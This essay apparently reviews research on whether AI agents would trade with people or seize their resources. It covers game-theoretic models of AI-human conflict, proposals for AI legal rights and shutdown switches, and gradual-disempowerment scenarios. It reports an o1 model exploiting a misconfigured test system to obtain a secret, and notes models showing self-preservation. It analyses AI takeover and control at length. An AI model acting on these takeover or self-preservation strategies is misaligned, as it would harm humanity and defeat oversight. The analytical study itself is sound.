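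Replacing human workers would remove the AI's main reason for sparing people whose land and energy it wanted, though it would not by itself give the AI a reason to harm anyone. A conqueror loses little by killing people whose work has no value to it. Thompson's reassurance about slavery fails for the same reason.

Thompson suggests that even if an AI needed nothing from people, they could still bribe it to stop activities that harmed them, such as polluting. The more they stood to lose, the more they would be willing to offer. But he does not explain what they could offer that such an AI would accept.

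### Whether a superintelligence would leave people alone

Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence would not spare the Earth just because there is vastly more energy elsewhere. Seen from the Sun, the Earth covers about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the sky. A superintelligence that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose that fraction of the energy if it left a gap for daylight to reach the Earth. The same fraction of Arnault's $170 billion is about $77. Arnault could easily afford to give a stranger $77, but that doesn't give him a reason to do it.

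An AI that cared about people even slightly might spare them, because doing so would take few of its resources. Yudkowsky estimates that everyone's bodies together run on about 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. He and Soares think an AI is unlikely to care even that much.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares built a mathematical model that makes the same reasoning more exact. They divide the universe into regions, each of which is in some state at each moment. The agent has a pool of resources and decides how much to allocate to each region. Its allocation determines which actions it can take there, and those actions can change the region's state and use up or produce resources. The agent gives each region's final state a score and adds up the scores:

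U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

Here sᵢ is the final state of region i, and Uᵢ is the score the agent gives it. The agent chooses the feasible plan with the highest total score. It is indifferent to a region if every possible state of that region gets the same score.

The main theorem concerns what Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a "cheap lunch", a plan that yields new resources from a region and eventually recovers any resources it uses. Solar panels are an example, since they take energy to make but later generate more than that. Suppose the agent could score at most 100 using only the rest of the universe, but 130 with resources from a cheap lunch in the region where people live. If the agent is indifferent to what happens in that region, every best plan includes getting resources from there.

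The result also covers an agent that cares a little about what happens in the human region. Suppose the best and worst possible states of that region differ by 20 points in the agent's scoring. The agent still won't leave the region alone, because the extra 30 points it could gain elsewhere outweigh any loss there. If the states differed by 40 points, the theorem would no longer apply, and the agent might leave the region alone or change it to suit its own preferences.

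Energy available elsewhere doesn't change this reasoning, because the agent can use both that and the Earth's resources. It would ignore the Earth only if stripping it would use more resources than it yields, which Benson-Tilsen and Soares find implausible. They estimate that each square metre of land receives around 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and that the plants and other living matter on it hold around 100 million joules of chemical energy. The living matter therefore holds only as much energy as about ten days of sunlight, so over time the agent would get more energy from the land itself.

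The theorem shows only that the agent would take some action that brings in new resources from the region, and buying parts from the people there would count. The agent would use force when force scores higher than trade, which Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect once the agent is much more powerful than humanity as a whole.

The model represents people's resistance in the rules that determine what follows from each action. If the agent sends machines to seize a power station and people destroy some of them, the agent permanently loses those resources, so the raid isn't a cheap lunch and the theorem doesn't cover it. The agent might still raid the power station if it expected to gain more than it lost. The theorem applies in full to an agent that can win without loss, but the model assumes that strength and can't be used to show whether any real agent would have it.

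The people in the model also make no choices of their own. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that the model can handle other agents only if the main agent has some general method of predicting the results of its actions. The model therefore does not separately describe how the others form expectations or decide whom to trust. Assadi's argument depends on those expectations and decisions, because his weaker AI systems protect human property out of fear that they will be robbed next.

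Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the theorem with a toy universe in which each region is a row of places marked 0, 1 or X. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1 to gain a unit of energy, which permanently turns that place into an X. It can also spend a unit of energy to change a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. If it doesn't care about the human region and there are enough 0s elsewhere, it burns every 0 and 1 in the human region except perhaps one. If it does care about the human region, it burns the 0s there or turns them into 1s, leaving at most one 0.

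People who wanted to keep the original pattern would lose either way. An agent can therefore ruin a region by caring about the wrong features of it, even if it also cares slightly about people. But the toy universe contains no one who could offer a trade or fight back, so it can't show whether either would change the agent's choice.

All these results assume an agent that always wants a higher score. A more easygoing AI might use a few gigawatts and stop. Yudkowsky replies that companies would regard such an AI as a failure and build a more ambitious one, because hard problems such as curing cancer require persistence. His example of persistence is OpenAI's o1 model, which the company tested on a computer security task in 2024. The program that o1 was supposed to break into had failed to start, so o1 used a misconfigured part of the test system to start a new copy and make it print the secret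 text that o1 had been told to find.

That is evidence that the model was persistent and willing to use routes the testers had not intended, but it doesn't show that the model had any goal beyond its assigned task. Thousands of people can work hard to cure a disease without wanting all the sunlight in the solar system, and an AI might do the same. Yudkowsky replies that even if a few systems were easygoing, a single ambitious one could use up what they left.

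## The view that the law decides which way pays

An AI certain to win a fight would have little reason to fear one, but a weaker agent has to consider that it might lose. Salib and Goldstein argue that such an agent would probably attack people anyway, even though both sides would be better off at peace, because present law doesn't reward it for staying peaceful. They propose changing the law so that an agent can get more by trading than by fighting.

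### What the law gives an AI system today

Under present law, an AI system is the property of whoever made it. The owner may copy, alter, restrict or delete it, and courts and police will protect the owner's right to do so. The system has no legal rights or duties.

Suppose an agent offers to design a vaccine for a hospital in return for computing time. The hospital could take the vaccine and then refuse to provide the computing time, and no court would hear the agent's complaint. Even if the hospital kept its word, the agent's owner could take the computing time. The owner could also forbid the deal, or promise the agent a share and then break the promise. An agent might control money through a company or a cryptocurrency wallet, but it would have no legal right to that money.

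The owner benefits from replacing a misaligned system with a better one, but everyone bears the risk that the system will fight back. Threatening the system with punishment would not help much, because a fine or a criminal penalty can't make it any worse off if it already expects its owner to delete it.

### Why both sides would attack

Salib and Goldstein call this situation a "state of nature", the philosophers' name for life without a government. They model it as a game between two players, people and AIs, each of which can attack the other or leave it alone. People attack by shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking complete control of it. The AI attacks by doing anything that would permanently stop people from pursuing their own goals. In each cell of this table, the first number is what the AI gets and the second is what people get:

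| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI leaves people alone | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If people attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by leaving them alone. If people leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by staying peaceful. So the AI does better by attacking, whatever people do. The same is true for people, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each if both stayed peaceful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

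The numbers are invented, and only their order matters. That order reflects four assumptions: the winner can use resources that the loser would have used, fighting destroys some of those resources, attacking is better than having to defend, and a war in which both sides attack destroys the most. If a surprise attack did so much damage that the attacker got only 2,500, neither side would gain by attacking a peaceful opponent, and peace could last. Salib and Goldstein accept that other models are possible, but they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest kind of conflict to escape.

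An "attack" in this game is always an attempt to disable the other side for good, because anything less would invite retaliation. The AI can't steal from one bank account and otherwise leave people in peace. The table therefore helps explain why an agent might start a war, but it gives little evidence about whether one would commit small thefts.

### Why a ban on deletion would not be enough

Some philosophers and scientists want to protect AI systems from deletion because the systems might one day be able to suffer. Salib and Goldstein ask whether such a right would also make people safer. A company that could not delete a misaligned system could still make it work for the company nearly all the time, or give most of its computers to a newer system. People's choices are now to exploit the AI or leave it alone, and the AI can attack or obey:

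| | People exploit the AI | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI obeys | 1,500, 3,500 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Without the right, an AI that does not resist gets nothing and people get 5,000. The right moves 1,500 from people to the AI. An exploited AI now gets more by obeying than by attacking, and people still get more by exploiting an obedient AI than by leaving it alone. Neither side gains by changing its behavior, so this outcome is stable.

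To see how fragile this arrangement is, let t be the amount that people give up. The AI obeys only if t is more than 1,000, which is what it would get by attacking. People go on exploiting the AI only if the amount they keep, 5,000 − t, is more than 3,000, so t must be less than 2,000. Any transfer between 1,000 and 2,000 meets both conditions.

If a lone attack yields 3,999 instead of 5,000, no transfer satisfies both sides. The AI still needs more than 1,000, but people can now give up only 999 before they would rather leave it alone. If the transfer is too small, the AI does better by attacking than by obeying. If it is large enough to satisfy the AI, people do better to stop exploiting it, and the AI then attacks them because it gets 3,999 that way instead of 3,000 by obeying.

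Even when the right works, it protects people only while they treat the AI badly. If they left the AI alone, it could gain by attacking them. The AI would also have reason to doubt that the right would last, since people lose whatever the AI gains from it. People might prefer to cancel the right and attack the AI, especially if they expected it to be stronger later.

### How small deals could make peace pay

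A buyer and a seller face a smaller version of the same problem. In Salib and Goldstein's example, each gets 3 if both keep the bargain and 1 if neither does. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Both would therefore cheat, so they don't make a deal. A court can change this by making the cheat pay damages. After legal costs, each side gets 2 if one of them cheats, so both do best by keeping the bargain. An ordinary court could deal in the same way with an agent that refused to pay.

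People and AIs could make many small contracts, exchanging a vaccine for some computing time, then another vaccine for more, and courts could enforce each one. A contract not to fight each other would be unenforceable, because if the AI broke it by destroying humanity, nobody would be left to sue or hear the case.

A deal worth 3 looks trivial beside an attack worth 5,000, but the two sides can make such deals again and again, while a successful attack ends all dealing. After 1,667 deals, each side has 5,001. The choice then becomes:

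| | People attack | People keep trading |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI keeps trading | 0, 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

Neither side now gains by attacking a partner who will keep trading. But if the AI expects people to attack, it still does better by attacking. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that both peace and war are stable outcomes in this game, so each side has to be fairly confident about what the other will do.

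How confident the AI must be that people will keep the peace depends on how much peace is worth. Suppose peace is worth 6,000 to each side, and the AI thinks people will keep it with probability p. The AI expects 6,000p from trading and 1,000 + 4,000p from attacking, so it should trade only if p is above 50%. If peace is worth only 5,001, p must be above 99.9%. If peace is worth 14,000, 10% is enough. Peace becomes possible once its value passes 5,000, but many more deals are needed to make it a safe choice for an AI that is unsure of people's intentions.

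The count of 1,667 also doesn't account for impatience. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just mean that more deals were needed, but if the AI is impatient enough, no number of deals is enough. Let the discount factor δ be the fraction of its value that a payoff keeps when it comes one deal later. An endless series of deals worth 3 each is then worth 3/(1 − δ) today, which is more than 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. If the two sides make one deal a day, the AI only needs to value a payoff a year away at about 80% of its value today. If they make one deal a year, it has to value that payoff at more than 99.94%. Trade is therefore much better at keeping the peace when deals are frequent or large.

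The model also probably makes attacking late in the game look worse than it would be. It gives an attacker the same total payoff however long it has been trading, so an AI that attacks loses everything it has earned. Salib and Goldstein's formal proof uses a shorter game with three deals worth 4 each and an attack worth 10. Three deals bring 12, which is more than 10, but an AI that could keep the 8 from its first two deals and then attack would have 18. If an AI keeps its earnings, trade remains the better choice only while the deals still to come are worth more than an attack. In the larger game, the AI must always expect the equivalent of another 1,667 deals, so a long history of peaceful trade would not by itself remove the incentive to attack.

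There is some evidence that trade reduces violence among people. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding that Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. A review of research on countries found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as with conflict. But in all these cases both sides are people with similar needs and abilities, so the findings are weak evidence about AIs that might come to need nothing from people.

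Salib and Goldstein accept that their argument depends on people having something to sell. An AI might buy land or computers from people for a while, but once it had what it wanted, people would need to sell their labor. Whether AIs would keep buying that labor, and at what wage, depends on whether the resource they are short of is chips or energy, which people also need.

### The rights they would grant and withhold

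Contracts would be useless to an agent whose owner could confiscate whatever it earned, so Salib and Goldstein would also let AIs own property, including money. They would add the right to sue under tort law, which lets people claim compensation for injuries and losses. Without that right, a person could threaten to destroy an agent unless it accepted a contract. In Portugal, for example, inquisitors targeted rich Jewish merchants because the threat of a trial let them extort the merchants' wealth. The merchants' contracts and property were of little use without protection from the inquisitors.

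Companies already have all three rights, although they are not people and pursue goals of their own. But Salib and Goldstein would not give AIs every right that people have. A right to improve themselves could let AIs become much stronger very quickly. A right to reproduce could let one agent make millions of copies of itself, and a right to privacy could let it develop weapons or new abilities in secret. Salib and Goldstein make no firm recommendation about voting or free speech. Foreign companies usually manage without a vote, because a government that taxed them too heavily would lose the benefits of their trade.

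Once an agent owns something, the law can threaten to take it away. A court could fine an agent for fraud, or bar it from certain kinds of business, as courts bar dishonest lawyers from practising. Salib and Goldstein suggest forbidding AIs to increase their own abilities without human supervision, to buy weapons or to invest in political influence. AIs might also have to keep records of how they use computing power and give regulators copies of their weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. An agent that secretly made itself stronger might not yet have harmed anyone, so the penalty would depend on how much closer the offence brought it to being uncontrollable. These penalties would deter only agents that thought people might catch them, as with Barnett's agent that had a career to lose.

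### Whether people would keep their word

People could grant these rights and later cancel them to seize what the AIs had earned. Salib and Goldstein reply that people would then lose the gains from future trade, whereas they would only benefit from cancelling a ban on deleting AIs. Salib and Goldstein also recommend granting the rights early, while AIs are still weak. People could force weak AIs to work for nothing, so paying them would be a convincing sign that people meant to cooperate later.

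This answer has to work for individual companies as well as for humanity. A company may gain by seizing its own agent's savings even if the seizure makes other agents distrust people. Salib and Goldstein rely on the law to prevent this, because judges and police would generally enforce the existing rules, so the promise would be only as secure as political support for those rules. *Consider granting AIs freedom*, though sympathetic to the idea, concedes that giving rights to misaligned AIs looks risky and would probably be very unpopular.

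Early rights might also be hard to withdraw if they turned out to be a mistake. Salib and Goldstein are not very worried about this. They expect that if some AIs tried to overthrow humanity and failed, people would unite against them and the AIs' rights would not prevent a response. This may reassure people, but it makes the promise of rights less valuable to AIs, because an agent could lose its rights over something a different agent did. Even a peaceful agent therefore has a reason to prepare for this.

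The AI scientist Yoshua Bengio objects that if AIs had rights, people would not be allowed to shut them down. He points out that some advanced models already show signs in experiments of trying to preserve themselves. *Thanks to Rights-Balancing, We Don't Need to Choose* quotes his objection and answers that the law already balances one person's rights against another's. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) develops this reply, arguing that an emergency procedure for switching off a dangerous AI would be at least as safe and practical if AIs had rights as if they were only property. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) adds that people can take an AI offline temporarily without permanently harming it, so a pause may not conflict with its rights.

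A temporary pause would be more compatible with trade than deletion, since an innocent agent could return to its work and its savings. But the procedure has to be quick enough to stop an attack and careful enough that peaceful agents don't expect to lose everything on a false alarm. *Against Coercion* (2026) goes much further than Salib and Goldstein in protecting agents. It proposes that an AI legally own its weights and the computers it needs to exist, and that this ownership be inalienable, like a person's right to bodily integrity. This would make the AI more secure, but it would also make it harder for people to stop an AI lawfully if they had misjudged it.

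### Whether AIs would keep theirs

An AI might keep its contracts while it was weak and use its earnings to prepare an attack. Salib and Goldstein answer that it would attack only if it could win and would gain more from winning than from continuing to trade. They expect that only an extremely powerful AI would meet the second condition, because any other AI would lose valuable resources in the fight and give up the benefits of people's work.

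If the first AIs considered for rights were already high-power systems, Salib and Goldstein write, "We are dead either way." Rights would also make little difference with low-power AIs, so their proposal is meant for AIs of moderate power.

Salib and Goldstein claim that rights can't make war with these AIs more likely, because without rights war is already almost certain in their model. The danger is that rights might delay the war until people had no chance of winning it. This would happen if a moderately powerful AI used its rights to become so strong that it no longer feared people or benefited from trading with them.

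Salib and Goldstein's argument is less convincing if war is not already almost certain. Suppose people could control a certain agent, but it would become dangerous if it had its own money. Salib and Goldstein reply that such an agent was probably never under reliable control, since it could also have got resources by persuading people to help it or by copying itself onto other computers. That may be true of some agents, but others could find it much easier to gain power by earning money legally than by escaping. Giving those agents rights would create a danger that did not exist before. A separate objection to the proposal is that even law-abiding AIs might become so wealthy that people lost influence.

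Each side can also foresee the change in power. This creates what political scientists call a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side can't trust the other to keep it once the other's position improves. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) explains that a side growing stronger cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms, so the declining side may prefer to act while it still can. Goldstein has himself argued elsewhere that commitment problems are unusually likely between people and AIs.

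Suppose people and an AI both know that the AI will become unbeatable after 1,000 more deals and will then take everything. On Salib and Goldstein's numbers, people can expect 3,000 from those deals and nothing afterwards, but they would get 5,000 from a surprise attack today. They therefore have reason to attack now, and the AI has reason to attack before they do. Trade can prevent an attack only if the deals made before the AI becomes unbeatable are valuable enough, or if neither side knows when the trading will end. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that peace in their model requires a game with no fixed last round.

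They suggest keeping power balanced between people and AIs by strengthening people as well as restricting AIs. A switch for shutting down a dangerous AI would not have to work every time, since even a moderate chance of success would make attacking riskier for the AI. People could also build a system that crippled the production of advanced AI chips if an AI attacked. This would be a serious loss to the AI but a smaller one to people, who can do most ordinary computing on other hardware.

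*Against Coercion* argues, much as Assadi does about property, that if there were several superintelligences, each might stay loyal so that the law would protect it from the others. But this doesn't explain why the superintelligences would include people in their agreement once people could no longer help enforce it.

### A peace that leaves people poorer

Salib and Goldstein compare peace with war. Mohseni instead compares peace with life before AI existed, and finds that people might not be better off. In a negotiation, people can count only on getting what they would have if the talks failed. By the time they negotiate with AIs, they might be competing with them for land and energy, so accepting even a bad offer could be better than refusing.

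In Mohseni's model, people and AIs divide a fixed stock of resources. Suppose technology from AI lets people produce ten times as much from the same resources. People then need a tenth of the stock to live as well as they did before AI. Suppose also that they could go on working with only 3% of it, though they would be much poorer.

If the AI could produce 80% as much without people as with them, it would give up to 20% of the resources to keep their help. Some agreements would then leave people better off than before AI. If it could produce 95% as much without them, it would give up at most 5%. People might accept this to avoid getting even less, but they would be worse off than if the AI had never existed, even though nobody had broken a contract or used force.

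Greater ability alone doesn't change this result. If the AI became twice as productive both with and without people's help, it would still give up the same share. The share depends on how much the AI needs people, or how much damage they could do. If it needed nothing from people, they would have to be able to destroy more than a tenth of what it could produce in order to secure the tenth of resources they needed.

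This gives some support to Salib and Goldstein's plan to threaten chip production, but the plan could fail if an AI's possible output grew and the damage people could do did not. Destroying 20 units would cut a possible output of 100 by 20%, but would cut a possible output of 1,000 by only 2%. The threat would remain effective if it could stop all chip production however large the industry became, and if the AI could not guard the factories or rebuild them quickly.

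Mohseni concludes that as people lose this kind of leverage, they will stay as well off as before only if AIs care about them enough. This conclusion depends on AIs needing people less and less. Mohseni notes that new kinds of work for people might keep appearing, in which case AIs might never become fully independent. The model therefore undermines the hope that trade could replace the work of giving AIs the right goals, but it doesn't refute the case for rights while AIs still need people.

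### What markets with AI agents would need

Salib and Goldstein assume that agents respond sensibly to incentives and that courts can hold each agent responsible for what it does. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, question how far economists can assume this. Developers train an agent to score well on some measure of success, but they can't specify everything they want, just as a contract can't cover every situation. As a result, nobody can be sure what goal the agent has learned.

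Researchers who trained a language model to write insecure computer code found that it also began suggesting that a user with marriage problems hire an assassin. In another study, the best model of 2024 did only 33% better than guessing on tests of economic reasoning in games and similar situations. That result is old, and Hadfield and Koh warn that findings about one generation of models may not apply to the next. But a penalty designed for an agent that wants money may have little effect on one that wants something else, however well it reasons.

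AI agents may also have ways of making promises that people lack. If two programs can read each other's code, each can agree to cooperate only if the other's code will make it do the same. In theory, this lets them cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma even if they meet only once and no court can enforce the agreement. People have no code to show an AI, and they can't yet read a model's weights well enough to know what the model will do. The technique might therefore help AIs trust each other long before it helps them make peace with people.

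Hadfield and Koh ask how the law should redraw the boundaries of the firm when agents do much of its work, and what legal institutions would encourage those agents to behave well. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) calls for people to design the rules of agent markets deliberately, while they still can. To enforce a contract, a court must know which agent made the promise and what that agent owns. This is harder to establish for software that can copy itself than for a company with a registered name and address.

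Hadfield and Koh describe a model by the economists Ely and Szentes that shows what could happen if people could not tell agents apart. Machines in the model can make either goods for people or more machines. A few "mutant" machines tend to multiply faster than the others, and buyers can't reliably distinguish them from machines that work properly. The mutants spread until the whole economy consists of machines making machines and people have nothing left to consume. A ban on unsupervised copying, such as Salib and Goldstein propose, would prevent this only if inspectors could find the machines that broke it.

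## The view that buying can end in the same loss of control as force

Some writers doubt that people would be much safer with AI agents that buy resources than with agents that steal them. An agent can use money to buy the means of force, and AI systems that never use force could still acquire so much income and property that people's choices no longer matter much. In Ely and Szentes's model, machines end up making only machines without robbing anyone, and these writers fear that ordinary markets could lead to a similar result.

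### Buying the means of force

Suppose an agent earns money, and people can still easily shut it down. It then rents servers in several countries and puts copies of itself on them. It buys generators to power them, pays a security firm to guard them, and hires lobbyists to oppose new rules on AI. All the sellers are happy with their deals, but the agent is now much harder to shut down.

Fearon's model of war shows how much people could lose. In the earlier example, an AI side with an 80% chance of winning could demand at least 75 of a pot worth 100, while one with a 50% chance would have to settle for between 45 and 55. If the AI side's purchases raise its chance from 50% to 80%, people's share falls from about half to at most a quarter, although the AI side has attacked nobody and broken no contract.

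People start with nearly all the soldiers, police and weapons, so an agent would have to buy a great deal to change the odds this much. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) explains why people might lose this advantage. Governments currently need people to serve in their security forces, and soldiers can refuse to act against the public. If a government replaces soldiers with machines, the public loses that protection. Rich companies can also pay to influence policy and public opinion, including opinion about AI.

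Salib and Goldstein suggest a ban on buying weapons and political influence. It would be easiest to enforce against purchases with no innocent use. It would be harder to enforce against purchases of generators and spare servers, because honest businesses need them too and an inspector can't tell from the receipt what the buyer plans to do.

### Companies that trade mainly with each other

The example above assumes an agent that wants protection from people. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch uses stories about a "production web" of automated companies to describe how people could lose control even if nobody planned it.

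The scenario begins with software that helps managers make more profitable decisions. The software soon does most of the managers' work, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies negotiate fastest, so they increasingly trade with each other. Eventually the group supplies all the materials, buildings, electricity and robots it needs, and can operate without buying anything from outside. These companies replace their workers, who receive generous retirement packages, and sell people many goods at very low prices.

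These companies find banks run by people too slow and switch to digital currencies, so regulators lose the payment records they relied on. Even the companies' own boards can't tell whether the companies are serving people or only keeping them content. Lawsuits fail because competition cases depend mainly on whether consumers are worse off, and consumers have never had so many cheap goods.

By the time people agree that the companies are pursuing harmful goals, the facilities are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies no longer need to please anyone. They gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines don't.

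In another version, the banks also automate, and governments demand detailed reports. But some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, and stricter countries must follow or fall behind. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up. Correcting or shutting down one AI might therefore change little, so Critch also wants to reduce the competitive pressure on all the companies.

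At the end of the story, the companies take the world's oxygen without buying it, and nobody can stop them because years of lawful trade have made them so strong. The story is therefore better evidence that buying can lead to taking than that buying alone could kill everyone.

Some readers asked why AI managers that served their shareholders would let those shareholders run out of food. Competition might force a company to reinvest most of its profits, but the shareholders could still decide what to do with the proceeds. Critch replied that boards would consult their AI managers less and less, because every meeting slowed the company down. Each board might want all companies to slow down, but none would want to do so alone.

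This explains how boards could lose track of their companies, but it is less clear that the companies would then let people starve. Feeding people might take so few resources that a company could do it and still compete. Critch agrees that supporting people would take very little in the long run, but he doubts that the advantage of ignoring human values is so small early on. He thinks companies that care only about gaining power could quickly overtake the rest in that early period.

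### Losing influence without losing property

Kulveit and colleagues extend this reasoning to governments and culture. Companies serve people partly because they need workers and customers, and governments listen to citizens partly because they need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI systems can do all this work better, companies and governments lose less by ignoring people. AI systems may also produce much of what people read and watch, which would give them influence over what people want. When people lose influence in one area, they can then lose it faster in another, as when rich companies lobby for laws that make them richer.

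Shares of wealth could change quickly if AI systems reinvest more of their income than people do. Suppose people own wealth worth 90 and AI systems own 10. Both earn 10% a year, but people spend all their income while the AI systems reinvest all of theirs. After about 23 years, the AI systems are as rich as people. After 50 years, the AI systems own 1,174 and people still own 90, which is about 7% of the total.

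People still have their original 90 and can live as well as before if prices don't rise. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, because people have lost influence without becoming poorer. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer afford what they need. Suppose a pensioner has an income of $30,000 a year and spends $6,000 of it on food. If AI companies bid for farmland to build solar plants and food prices rise fivefold, food will take her whole income and leave nothing for rent, even though nobody has touched her savings.

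### Sealed and permeable economies

People might prevent this by limiting what agents can buy outside their own markets. *Virtual Agent Economies*, by Nenad Tomašev and his colleagues at Google DeepMind, uses the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets where agents trade with each other. Such an economy is permeable if events in it can affect the human economy and vice versa, and impermeable if it is sealed off. Tomašev and his colleagues expect a very permeable agent economy to emerge by accident unless people deliberately build something else. In practice, agents would then be taking part in the human economy.

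Some researchers worry that a crisis among agents could spread to people. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading seems to have caused a sudden market collapse, and agents could trade just as fast in many more markets. Sealing off the agent economy completely would keep a crisis from spreading, but agents could then do nothing for people. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) calls this the leakage problem. It recommends monitoring and controlling every connection to the outside, and testing several designs on narrow tasks first.

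One possible barrier is a separate currency for agents. An agent with a million credits could rent computers from other agents, but it could buy farmland or hire guards only if it could exchange its credits for ordinary money. *Virtual Agent Economies* suggests some human oversight of these exchanges and calls for tamper-proof records of everything agents do. In Critch's story, however, digital currency hides the companies' dealings from regulators. A separate currency would therefore help only if people could see the transactions and control the exchange.

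Another proposal is to give every user the same amount of agent currency, which their agents would use to bid for shared resources such as computing time and data. Under a test from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, the division would be fair if no user preferred another's resources and leftover currency to their own. For example, it could be fair even if one user got a few hours of computing at busy times and another got many hours overnight. Users might have to prove they are real people, so that nobody could claim extra currency by inventing thousands of identities.

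Equal shares of currency would make users' wealth matter less, but some users would still have better agents. Early studies suggest that more capable agents negotiate better deals, so rich users could buy better agents and use them to become richer. Equal shares would also do little to constrain an agent that pursues its own goals, unless it cannot earn or steal currency from others.

Tomašev and his colleagues propose three levels of supervision. AI overseers would watch the markets and flag suspicious activity, automated systems could freeze accounts and gather evidence, and human experts would decide the most difficult cases. The rules might first apply to a small agent economy, such as one that manages a university campus's energy supply. But no single company or country can control how permeable the whole agent economy is. If one country kept its agents' markets separate and another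 did not, businesses might move to the second, as they do in Critch's story.

### Whether owners would share the gains

Barnett thinks people could do well without keeping agents' wealth separate. In an online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, Ian Turner asked him what people could offer AIs that did almost everything better. Barnett answered that people in a lawful society could own property as well as sell their labour. If AI companies want more land, its owners can charge more for it. Higher farmland prices would not threaten the pensioner in the earlier example if she owned enough farmland.

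People could also save more. If they reinvested half their income in the example above, their wealth would grow by 5% a year, and after 50 years they would own 47% of the total instead of 7%.

Millidge (2025), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, doubts that owning today's capital would keep people in control. Before the industrial revolution, most wealth was in land. Factories then earned much higher returns, and industrialists who started with far less soon overtook the landowners. If the AI systems in the example earned 20% a year while people's savings still grew by 5%, people would own only about 1% of all capital after 50 years. They would be more than eleven times as rich as before but have little say in what the economy produced.

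The landowners could have bought shares in factories, and people could buy shares in AI companies, but owning shares doesn't always bring control. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) warns that investors might get the best returns by pooling their money and letting a few people or AI agents decide how to use it. The investors could then grow rich while having almost no influence over the companies they owned.

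Some writers would accept such a loss of influence. *The Moral Argument for Giving AIs Autonomy* describes a "peaceful human disempowerment" in which people have a smaller share of wealth and authority but live safely alongside AIs. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* adds that people are often selfish and incompetent, so AI systems with good values might make better decisions. Their better judgment would be a reason to want such systems in charge, but it doesn't show that markets would put them there. Turner also asked Barnett what "lawfully" would mean once people had lost their influence over courts and police. A property right is worth much less if its owner can't get it enforced.

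### Taxes and a government that no longer needs taxpayers

Governments could tax AI companies and share the money. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) recommends policies such as a wealth tax and a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, if AI replaces most human labour. In the original example, if the government took half of the AI systems' income and gave it to people, who spent it, people would still own 44% of all wealth after 50 years.

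Kulveit and colleagues object that these payments make people dependent on the government just as the government stops depending on them. *By Default, Capital Will Matter More Than Ever After AGI* likewise warns that powerful people would have less reason to care about everyone else. Politicians who needed votes would still have a reason to continue the payments, but they might also need money from the companies that wanted the payments to end.

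*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares this future with countries that live on oil income, such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman. It claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty, which isn't true of Saudi Arabia or Oman. Those two countries better illustrate how a government can keep its citizens fairly comfortable while giving them little political power. The paper recommends passing a tax on AI use early, while governments still need their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues also see taxes and limits on AI ownership as ways to gain time, but not as a permanent solution.

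### Time to respond

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that work on preventing takeovers and coups is more urgent than work on preventing a slow loss of wealth, because a violent takeover might succeed before people could organise against it, whereas a slow loss would give them years of warning. Powerful AIs or people would also be trying to bring about a takeover or coup.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, doubts that people would let the slow decline continue. He criticises Kulveit and colleagues for considering feedback that makes the problem worse but not feedback that might stop it. People act on what they expect, as when a false rumour makes customers empty a sound bank. Workers who expected AI to make them powerless might strike or vote for strict limits long before that happened. But Jedlička thinks such reactions could cause serious conflict, so a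 transition that began with lawful trade might still turn violent.

Even years of warning help only if people act on them. After ten years in the original example, the AI systems' wealth is 26 and people's is 90, and people could probably still change the rules. After 50 years, the AI systems are thirteen times as rich as people. The companies in Critch's stories keep people comfortable, which makes an early response less likely. In one story, a late shutdown would require a civil war, partly against people who depend on the companies to survive.

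### Who owns the AI systems

The example of growing wealth assumes that the AI systems own themselves. Under present law their makers own them, so the same growth would make some people very rich. How people lose control depends on who the owners are:

| Owners of the AI systems | Who receives the income | How most people could lose control |
|---|---|---|
| The public, through shares or a state fund | Most people | They leave decisions to AI managers and can't take them back |
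| A small group of people | That group | The group no longer needs anyone else's work or consent |
| The AI systems themselves | The AI systems | They save more or earn higher returns than people |

Yang and Zhai (2025), in *Ten Principles of AI Agent Economics*, expect most agents to remain the property of people or organisations. They think agents with their own resources and a goal of survival would be too risky and not useful enough to become common. Critch's story doesn't depend on such agents, because in it human boards gradually lose control of their companies. Barnett's answer depends on people owning a good deal of property and courts continuing to protect it.

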